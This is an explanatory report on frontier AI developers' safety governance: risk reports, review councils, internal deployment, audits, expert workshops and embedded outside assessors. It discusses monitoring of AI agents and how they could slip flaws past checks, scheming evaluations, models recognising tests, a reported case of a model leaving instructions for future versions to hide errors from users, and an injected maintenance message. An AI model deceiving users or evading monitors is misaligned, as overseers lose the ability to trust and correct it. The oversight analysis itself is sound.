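Anthropic's staff write the reports, and the decisions rest mainly with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Above them are the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose members of its board. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison that covers Anthropic's policy before version 3, records that high-risk cases went to both bodies. The Trust's power over appointments gives it some influence even where it does not decide about a model, but appointing board members is a slow way to influence a release that is days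 away.

That earlier policy already required an argument much like those in the risk reports. If models might pursue goals of their own, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks and explained how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. This puts the burden of proof about a model's safety on the company rather than its critics.

Anthropic has also moved some checks to before training begins. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said in late 2026 that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before pre-training its next generation of models. Anthropic now also assesses major algorithmic improvements for safety, and for their effect on monitoring, before using them in training. If a new method makes a model's reasoning unreadable, it is much better to find out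 before spending months training a model that depends on it.

### From a threat model to a conclusion

In a hypothetical case, a company's staff want to use a new model to write code. The threat model is that the model hides a security flaw in the company's own software and someone later exploits it. The risk report must estimate how often the model would try this, how often a flaw would get past the checks and how much harm it could do.

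Testers run 300,000 coding sessions and never see the model try to plant a flaw. They also plant 100 flaws themselves to test the checks. An automated monitor finds 92, and human reviewers find four of the remaining eight, so four go undetected. The report concludes that the risk is very low.

The tests don't yet support that conclusion. If something never happens in 300,000 independent trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that it happens less often than about 1 time in 100,000. If staff run 200,000 sessions a week, they will run 5.2 million in six months. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the model would try to insert a flaw 52 times, and about two flaws would end up hidden in the company's software. The true number may well be zero, but the tests cannot establish that, and they are even weaker evidence if the model can tell a test from real work.

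The company could run more tests, improve the monitor or keep the model away from its most sensitive code. It could also argue that a hidden flaw would do limited harm because a separate system protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Each would support the conclusion differently, and a good report makes clear which matters most, because a conclusion that depends entirely on the model never trying to cause harm would be overturned by a single attempt in real use.

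### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and councils

Google DeepMind bases its process on Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could create a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing about them. It doesn't wait for a model to reach one. It sets alert thresholds in its tests, which are meant to give a warning before the model gets there. If the dangerous level were 80% on some test, for example, the company might set the alert at 60%, so that staff had time to prepare safeguards before a stronger version arrived. (These numbers are invented.)

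When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff write a response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes Google DeepMind's rule that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the plan. These bodies include the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council.

Requiring a council's approval is stronger than asking for its advice, because the council can block the plan. But the rule introduces the councils with "such as" and joins them with "and/or", so an outsider can't tell which of them will review a particular model. This matters because two of the councils belong to Google DeepMind and the third belongs to its parent company, and the third might reject a plan that the other two would approve.

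Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, called for safety case reviews before the external launch of a model that had reached a relevant critical level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extended these reviews to large-scale use inside the company. Google DeepMind revised the framework again in April 2026.

In all three companies, employees write the main documents. The differences lie in what starts a review and who has the last word:

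| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | A capability level or a move to the next stage | Mainly the reporting calendar | An alert threshold |
| Main documents | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Frontier Safety Roadmap and risk reports | Response plan and safety case |
| First readers | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more councils |
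| Who decides | Leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The councils approve the response plan |
| Who stands above them | The board and its safety committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Depends on which council acts |
| Checks before public release | Review before internal use; safety documentation for training as a goal | Safety and security standards before pre-training | Safety case before some large-scale internal use |

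OpenAI gives the most detailed public account of the stages. Anthropic's regular reports make it easier to follow a problem over time. Google DeepMind gives its internal reviewers the most formal power, because they approve plans instead of only commenting on them. These differences don't show which company makes the best decisions, since reviewers can have more or less influence in practice than their formal role gives them.

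### Why internal use was the weakest stage

Developers first designed their reviews mainly around public release. This made sense while the main worry was that a stranger would ask a chatbot for help with a weapon. A company has fewer employees than public users, knows them better, and can dismiss them if they misuse a model.

This reasoning is much weaker once models can act on their own. A model that employees use may have access to source code and security systems that customers never reach. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞. A review held only before public release would not have covered that model.

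The Future of Life Institute asked five companies how much safety testing they required before a model went into broad internal use. OpenAI said that models at the Critical level would need additional safeguards during development, whether or not it released them, and that it had no such models at the time. Another company said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal use, and a third said it required the same effort for internal and external deployment.

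The companies also differed on whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal use. Of the three that answered, one said before, one said after, and one said that only the tests for certain risks came before.

The answers about safeguards gave even less detail. OpenAI referred to its previous answer. Two other companies restricted access to model versions that lack the usual refusals, and one of them also kept records of all internal use for at least 30 days. No company selected the option of analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity, although one wrote that its safeguards depended on the product and the type of harm. Keeping records helps investigators afterwards, but it doesn't stop abnormal activity if no one is reading them.

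Practice has changed since then, at least at OpenAI, which now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. In August 2026 Constantin estimated that this new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. That is enough to give a company reason to ask which internal uses need monitoring, and a small experiment with no network access may not need it.

Another argument for letting employees use a model early is that they find problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not caught, partly because its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to write new evaluations. Employees might never have found these failures if they had waited for perfect tests.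 But the example supports small, closely watched trials much more than company-wide access.

Outsiders usually learn little about the period when a developer uses a model internally before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had access to its model Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it publicly, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. They propose that a developer write a new risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In the report, the developer would argue that the model is safe to use and describe the safeguards and the remaining risk.

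Maheshwari and colleagues want one reporting format that would satisfy California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, all of which deal with risks from internal use. It would save developers from describing the same model three times and make it easier for regulators to compare companies. Each report could usually focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model. Developers would mostly share indicators of insider threats with regulators in confidence, because publishing how a company monitors its staff could help someone avoid being caught.

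The proposal would add the most where companies now define their duties narrowly. OpenAI's framework for regulators applies to models it has released. It applies to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that come from a model getting around oversight. Those risks would include an agent evading monitoring, but perhaps not an employee using an unreleased model to attack a rival.

Companies still write the reports on their own models. A report can also come too late if employees start using the model before the safety team finishes writing. The guide is strongest if the company has to complete the report before that use begins. Amodei has proposed going further, with a law that would require companies to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using one internally, and would let regulators block either step.

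Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress has outpaced several existing practices, especially because risks now emerge during development itself. The institute wants to work with developers to write better technical practices and does not seek to impose requirements.

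### Who checks the checkers

Large companies in other industries often divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". The first line is the people who do the risky work and have to control it, such as the engineers who run a training cluster. The second, such as a safety or compliance team, sets rules and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

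OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fits best in the second line. It reviews models and safeguards, and decides whether to publish an incident when staff disagree. An internal auditor would check whether the group saw every model it should have and whether anyone followed up on its recommendations. The auditor should not report to the leaders whose decisions are under review, since they could ignore an awkward finding or cut the auditor's budget.

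Few developers promise an internal audit that covers safety decisions. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve published safety frameworks 0% for internal audit. Some of those companies may have auditors that their frameworks don't mention, but an ordinary corporate auditor who checks expenses and passwords is of little use for model safety unless the job also includes reviewing safety decisions.

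*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that independent checks covered whole-company governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Outside testers examine particular models and safeguards, and other firms certify information security, but there may be no one checking whether the company followed its own release procedure.

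They describe audits at three levels. A model-level audit examines the model itself, for example by checking whether dangerous-capability tests reflect what the model really does or whether its filters hold up under attack. This gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date as soon as someone finds a new way round the filters. It also doesn't protect against theft of the model's weights.

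A system-level audit examines the systems and procedures around the model, such as access controls, activity logs and incident response. IT auditors have many of the skills it requires. A governance-level audit checks who can approve a release, who can override a safety committee and whether staff know where to raise a concern. It costs the least, and its findings stay valid the longest because committees change more slowly than models.

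Suppose an auditor finds from access logs that employees used 14 new models over six months, but the safety team has records of only 11 reviews. The auditor can ask about the other three without understanding machine learning. They may have been minor updates that didn't need a review, or a team in a hurry may have skipped it. Either answer is useful to the board. Even if all 14 models had been reviewed, the records wouldn't show whether the reviews were any good, so this cheaper audit can't entirely replace one that examines their quality.

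Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between annual audits. They recommend auditing fast-changing technical controls more often than, for example, the structure of a committee. Continuous checks would catch problems sooner but take up more of the engineers' time.

The company also has to decide who does the work. Its own employees can see secrets with less risk of a leak, but they may hesitate to criticise their employer. An outside firm is more independent, but it would need access to some of the company's most valuable information. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which an internal chief auditor brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. For instance, a specialist might examine sensitive test results in a secure room, or get access to a system for only a few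 days. OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also work on site, but they come from outside organisations and do not replace an audit team that answers to the board.

The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to make someone responsible for checking whether they manage systemic risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It does not require a traditional audit department. OpenAI says it reviews its framework for regulators at least every 12 months and will write a plan to fix any failure to follow the Code. Its legal staff choose factors for that review and oversee changes to the framework. The review is closer to a second-line compliance check than to an independent audit, because the legal team would in part be judging its own work.

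## Workshops, consultations and outside assessors

Developers also consult outsiders, because a company that reviews its own safety work can miss things that its staff don't know or would rather not find. A water engineer might attend a workshop for a day, while a professional assessor might spend months inside the company with access to unreleased models. Neither can usually stop a release, and their influence depends on how much they see, whether they can publish it and whether the company has to respond to them.

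*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) explains that risk management standards such as ISO 31000 define communication as sending information to an audience, and consultation as asking for feedback in the expectation that it will influence a decision. By that definition, a workshop held after a company has settled the release date and the safeguards does not count as consultation.

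### How a facilitated workshop works

Suppose a developer wants to sell an AI agent that helps run the control software at 200 water utilities. (The example and its figures are invented.) The company first sets the scope. The workshop chair asks how likely it is that, within a year, the agent will cause at least one utility to cut off more than 10,000 homes for over a day, because "Is the agent safe?" is too vague to answer with a number. The company also says what it is willing to change. If the release date is fixed but the agent's permissions are not, participants should know that before they agree to attend.

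The chair, who comes from outside the product team, invites eight people: two of the developer's engineers, three utility operators, a security researcher, an insurer and a manager from a hospital that depends on the water supply. The chair chooses this mix because the company's usual advisers, though easier to invite, may all know the same things.

A week before the meeting, participants receive written scenarios. In one, the agent misreads a faulty sensor and shuts down a pump at night. In another, an attacker hides instructions in a maintenance message. Participants can add their own scenarios, and outsiders are often most useful for this.

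Each participant then writes down an estimate and the reasons for it without seeing anyone else's. The first estimates are 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%, with a median of 2.5%. The chair shows the group all eight and asks whoever gave the highest and lowest estimates to explain their reasons. The 20% came from the operator of a small utility, who knows that many such utilities have nobody on site at night. The engineers had assumed that a worker could always switch to manual control within an hour.

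After the discussion, everyone writes a second estimate in private. These range from 2% to 15%, and the median has risen to 5.5%. The first median would have been the same even if the operator had written 90%, so a company that relied on it and skipped the discussion would have missed the most important fact.

The chair shouldn't push the group to agree, because the gap between 2% and 15% shows how uncertain the answer is. The written record should include both estimates, the reasons for each, and what would narrow the gap, in this case a phone call to each utility. Participants check the record before it goes to management to make sure the company's note-taker has represented their views accurately.

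Management then has to answer every recommendation:

| Recommendation | Decision | Reason | Owner and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask all 200 utilities whether they have night staff | Accepted | Most of the disagreement depends on this | Head of customer support, 1 March |
| Require a person to approve any change to a pump | Accepted | It prevents the faulty-sensor scenario | Product manager, before release |
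| Let utilities refuse updates to the model | Rejected | The company wants to fix security flaws within hours | Chief executive |
| Repeat the workshop after six months | Deferred | It depends on how many incidents occur | Safety lead, 1 June |

The participants cannot reverse the rejection, but they can see who made it and why. If an update later shuts down a pump, nobody can claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

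### Estimates from experts who never meet

Some facilitators use the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. They run the rounds in writing and keep participants anonymous to one another, so nobody can defer to a famous participant. However, the exchange is slower, and participants can't question each other as easily.

SaferAI, which scored the safety frameworks, used a Delphi study in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Its researchers built nine models of cyberattacks and divided each attack into steps. They gave experts the scores that an AI model might get on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked how a model with those scores would change the number of real attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do.

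SaferAI combined the answers in a simulation that repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a range of outcomes instead of one number. It found that AI made attacks faster, more effective and able to reach more targets, though the main reason differed by type of attack. The result is closer to a measurement of risk than a test score is, because a test score doesn't measure how many criminals would use the model. It still depends on judgement, and there is little data on real attacks to check it against.

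SaferAI also used language models to simulate experts, which makes it easy to redo the estimates when a new model comes out. But the simulated experts were trained on much the same text, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who have defended different networks.

Meta's safety framework includes threat-modelling workshops with experts but adds that the "exact format may vary". Stelling and colleagues gave Meta half marks, partly for these workshops, and that seems about right. Some flexibility is useful because a workshop on malware needs different people and scenarios from one on pathogens. But a two-hour video call among friendly advisers would also meet Meta's commitment. Meta could rule that out, and still keep the format flexible, by promising to collect private estimates and answer each recommendation in writing.

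### Who writes the shared documents

Developers also help produce shared documents for the whole field. The Frontier Model Forum consults its member companies and invited specialists, then writes up the results itself. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes one kind of outside assessment that checks how a developer ran its own tests and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. Another kind uses independent methods, which matters because a developer could carry out a badly designed test perfectly. The Forum writes that developers "may engage" assessors at the times and depths most likely to give useful results, which leaves the choice to the developers, who are also the Forum's members.

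In October 2025, the Oxford memo by Ziosi and colleagues compared five developers' frameworks with international standards. It found that the frameworks differ in what triggers a consultation and how deeply outsiders are involved. The memo recommends that future standards require clear triggers and an explanation of how outside advice affects the final decision. None of its 23 authors listed an affiliation with an AI developer, and most came from universities, research institutes, nonprofits and standards bodies. They could criticise the companies freely, but the companies don't have to reply.

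Singapore's government hosted a two-day meeting in May 2026 that brought the companies and their critics together. Casper and Mindermann (2026), with a third lead writer, Oskar Galeev, set out the results in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. They contributed as individuals, so their participation doesn't commit their employers to anything.

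The Singapore document lists research priorities, and a companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, such as making them easy to interrupt. The document describes itself as "not a policy document". It also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability, which suggests that agreement on research won't by itself change what companies do.

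Many of the same people take part in these processes. Four of the Oxford authors also contributed in Singapore, where Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum sat on the steering committee. This overlap helps good ideas spread, but it also means that similar recommendations in several documents are not independent.

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice was the largest of these exercises. The European Commission's AI Office invited developers, other businesses, academics and civil society groups to take part, and nearly 1,000 participants joined from September 2024. Thirteen independent experts, who chaired or vice-chaired four working groups, wrote three drafts, took comments on each and published the final text in July 2025.

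Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected that this gave the companies privileged access. The chairs needed to know what developers could realistically do, and a company may not explain its security in front of 1,000 people. But others could have judged the companies' influence better if they could have read what each company asked for.

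Signing the Code was optional, and Meta declined. The Code is the only one of the four processes that created obligations, because a company that signs has to follow the text.

| Process | Who took part | Who held the pen | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies and invited specialists | The Forum | Nobody |
| Oxford memo | 23 authors, none listed as working for a developer | The same authors | Nobody |
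| Singapore Consensus | More than 100 contributors, including company staff | Three lead writers, with a steering committee | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice | Nearly 1,000 participants | 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs | Companies that signed |

### Testing a model from outside

Outside assessors examine a company's models or safeguards directly, so they depend less on what the company chooses to tell them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company uses outside assessors to validate its safety claims, protect against blind spots and make risks more transparent.

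The oldest approach is to recruit many individual testers. Before it launched GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them, according to its entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A group this varied can find failures that staff in San Francisco would miss. But each tester sees only a small part of the evidence, so none is well placed to judge whether the company should release the model.

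Government institutes can bring more expertise and, in some fields, classified knowledge. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) notes that the company's agreements with the American and British institutes are voluntary, so their access depends on OpenAI's permission.

Specialist organisations test for particular dangers. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models, according to July 2026 results listed in its *Scheming research*.

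OpenAI has published a more worrying finding about the same model. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This doesn't contradict Apollo's finding, which compared the model's overall risk with that of other models. But an assessor questioning a nearly finished model could easily miss the evidence found in the training records.

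Questioning a model is even less reliable when the model can recognise that it is being tested, a problem Bengio and colleagues noted. Apollo Research argues in *All Governances Papers* that outside evaluators therefore need "white-box" access, which lets them study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Apollo has an obvious interest in more access for evaluators, but its argument could still be right.

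METR has tried assessing whole companies instead of single models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

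METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of model releases, so it can cover models that companies never release to the public. In return for this access, METR accepts the approval step. METR writes the conclusions, but readers can't check a conclusion if a company has withheld the evidence for it.

### Two reviews inside OpenAI

In 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI's premises to examine the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they worked from 21 July to 11 August with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

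The reviewers found weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so the results were already partly out of date when they finished.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions. There is good reason to withhold detailed instructions for evading a monitor, but disclosing whether the redactions affected the conclusions would not help attackers. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency next time.

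A separate team of two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A company can therefore limit a review by restricting its time, even when it shares a great deal of information.

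### The November 2026 agreements

In September, OpenAI set out four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers often accept such a delay, but it needs an end date. Otherwise, a company could postpone publication by leaving the problem unfixed.

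On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors:

| | Task | Extent | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Relevant code, training data and results, and unfinished versions of models |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with training and monitoring records |
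| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour | A continuing collaboration | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo's task is the most clearly defined. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting oversight, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Any one of these claims could be false while the other three are true, so OpenAI should be able to use the results to decide where to look for a problem.

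METR can set its own priorities within the training run. OpenAI acknowledges only in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on an agreement about its scope.

Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. This arrangement may help safety a lot, since the people who can fix a model will hear about its faults directly, but it is less useful to someone who wants an independent opinion of OpenAI.

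Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of the terms. The nonprofit accepts no payment, and OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the six-week assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two organizations plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

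### Redaction and attestation

Apollo and Transluce can both publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can restrict the evidence they publish. Apollo's agreement allows OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. These grounds are broad, since almost anything about a frontier model could count as intellectual property.

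Transluce must show OpenAI its report before publication and cannot publish results on unreleased models. The second restriction is serious because an unreleased model accounted for most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people above OpenAI's management will see the unpublished results.

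Transluce can also take a dispute over access or redactions to that committee. It will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. METR and Redwood did not have this freedom in the summer. It may be the most valuable improvement in the new terms, because readers can see which areas the assessors could not examine, even if they can't know what was there.

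Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell its assessors only if it can establish the fact independently or if OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitor was switched off one weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs it has access to, or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If the logs didn't confirm the gap and OpenAI declined to attest to it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer had said.

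The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and readers from mistakes, such as an engineer misremembering which weekend something happened. It also gives the company some control over facts that only its employees know, which may include the most important ones, such as who ignored a warning.

### How the terms compare with the September pledge

On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access like that of its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's.

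The biggest differences are in access to people and conversations. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, which might well deter employees from raising concerns about management.

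OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. All three had worked closely with outside assessors, though as former employees they may hold a grudge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. He thinks the firings, justified or not, could make remaining staff more reluctant to talk.

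OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to a rival, and access to Slack would expose much more than safety discussions. These are good reasons to start with a limited pilot, but OpenAI knew about all of them in September, when Altman made the promise without mentioning them.

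Anthropic deserves credit for making the pledge first, but it doesn't seem to have published comparable terms. An outsider can't tell who would approve its evaluators, whether they would have access to internal messages or what they could publish. OpenAI is easier to criticise partly because it and its assessors have disclosed much more.

Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, Apollo might establish that a model never attempted sabotage and have no reason to ask whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed that model before employees started using it. An internal audit of safety decisions would fill this gap.

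### Participation without a veto

The planner Sherry Arnstein warned in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that officials can invite people to take part without giving them any power. Writing about American programmes for poor neighbourhoods, she ranked participation on eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win residents' support or "cure" them. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because residents may speak but officials still decide. Residents share or hold power only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

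Most of the ways outsiders can take part in AI developers' decisions are in the middle of this ladder. Workshop participants and commenters on the EU Code are on the consultation rung. Embedded assessors are slightly higher because they negotiate their terms and, in Transluce's case, can appeal to a board committee. OpenAI can still release a model despite objections from any of these groups.

Arnstein worried that this arrangement lets those in power claim they considered every side. OpenAI cites its assessors as support for its promise of independent assessment under the White House Accord. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of what the assessors examine. It also objects to calling the assessments "collaborations". Even an unpaid assessor has some reason to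 soften criticism if they hope to return for a longer visit.

The METR and Redwood researchers had no veto over releases, but their work led OpenAI to fix weaknesses in its monitoring. Specialists without a veto can still notice problems, and their published findings can reach directors, customers and legislators who do have power over the company. A veto would also create problems. A small, unelected nonprofit would be deciding whether millions of people could use a product, and after approving a release, it might be slow to admit that it had missed something.

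This defence works well for assessors who can publish their findings and say what the company refused to show them. It is much weaker for a private workshop, where the company can ignore the advice without anyone outside knowing. It also doesn't fully answer Arnstein, because the residents she wrote about had to live with the outcome, whereas METR and Apollo take part because of their expertise. Giving them a veto would move power from one group of specialists to another and still leave the hospital manager in the water example with none.

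## The case for voluntary plans that can be revised

Reviewers and outside assessors mostly work within plans that developers write themselves and can revise. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that this makes the plans useful while the science is at an early stage, though many critics see it as the plans' main weakness.

Karnofsky starts with nuclear power, where American regulators can quantify the risk of an accident because they study a limited set of events, those that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. A developer worried about biological weapons would need to know which steps of the work a model makes easier, for which weapons and for which people. It would also need to know whether its safeguards can stop a determined user or someone who steals the model. In 2024 there were no models this dangerous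 to study and no past attacks to count, so firm answers might come only once such models exist. Karnofsky thinks mature, widely used methods could take decades to develop, as they did in other industries.

Karnofsky wants companies to treat risk management the way they treat their products, by releasing an early version, finding out what is wrong with it and improving it. Some people would rather delay AI development until the science is ready, and others would delay regulation, but he finds both options unappealing because the wait could be so long. He calls the first safety frameworks "a sort of minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest version that people can use. Google DeepMind similarly described its framework as "exploratory", and Anthropic called its commitments "our current best guess".

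Karnofsky thinks a company without one of these vague plans would most likely have put off managing the risk until it was clearer. He therefore considers a nuclear safety study the wrong comparison, though the plans look poor next to one. He asked critics to look less at rigour and more at how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them. By that standard, the companies were doing badly in December 2024, when they had published few revisions.

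Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. A month after the article appeared, he joined Anthropic full-time to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### What has happened since 2024

Revisions are now frequent, at least at Anthropic, which has issued seven new versions of its policy since the article. The science has been as slow as Karnofsky feared. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's explanation of its February rewrite, describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long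 that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

This supports Karnofsky's view that nobody could have waited for rigour. It was also a problem for the first generation of plans, which required a company to add safeguards once a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. It added the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act.

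### Why Anthropic rebuilt its policy

Anthropic says it also rewrote the policy because governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and because the safeguards it had planned for the most capable models were too much for one company to manage alone. For example, the research institute RAND says it is "currently not possible" to reach the level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

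Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains why the company no longer promises the industry-wide measures unconditionally. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. A company that sells models has an obvious interest in believing this. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewritten policy, but they largely accept the reasoning in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI.

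In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic, expects people to write more honest risk reports when an unwelcome conclusion wouldn't force the company to pause. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models had not crossed them, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

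He is probably right about the pressure, but removing the consequence is only one way to relieve it. Anthropic could also have kept the consequence and let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

The new roadmap also reflects Karnofsky's finding that staff worked hardest towards goals that were ambitious but achievable. He compares this to a runner who goes faster when chasing a personal best than when chasing a world record. One of Anthropic's goals is to build central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models.

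### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. Frontier models may become able to cause severe harm within a few years.
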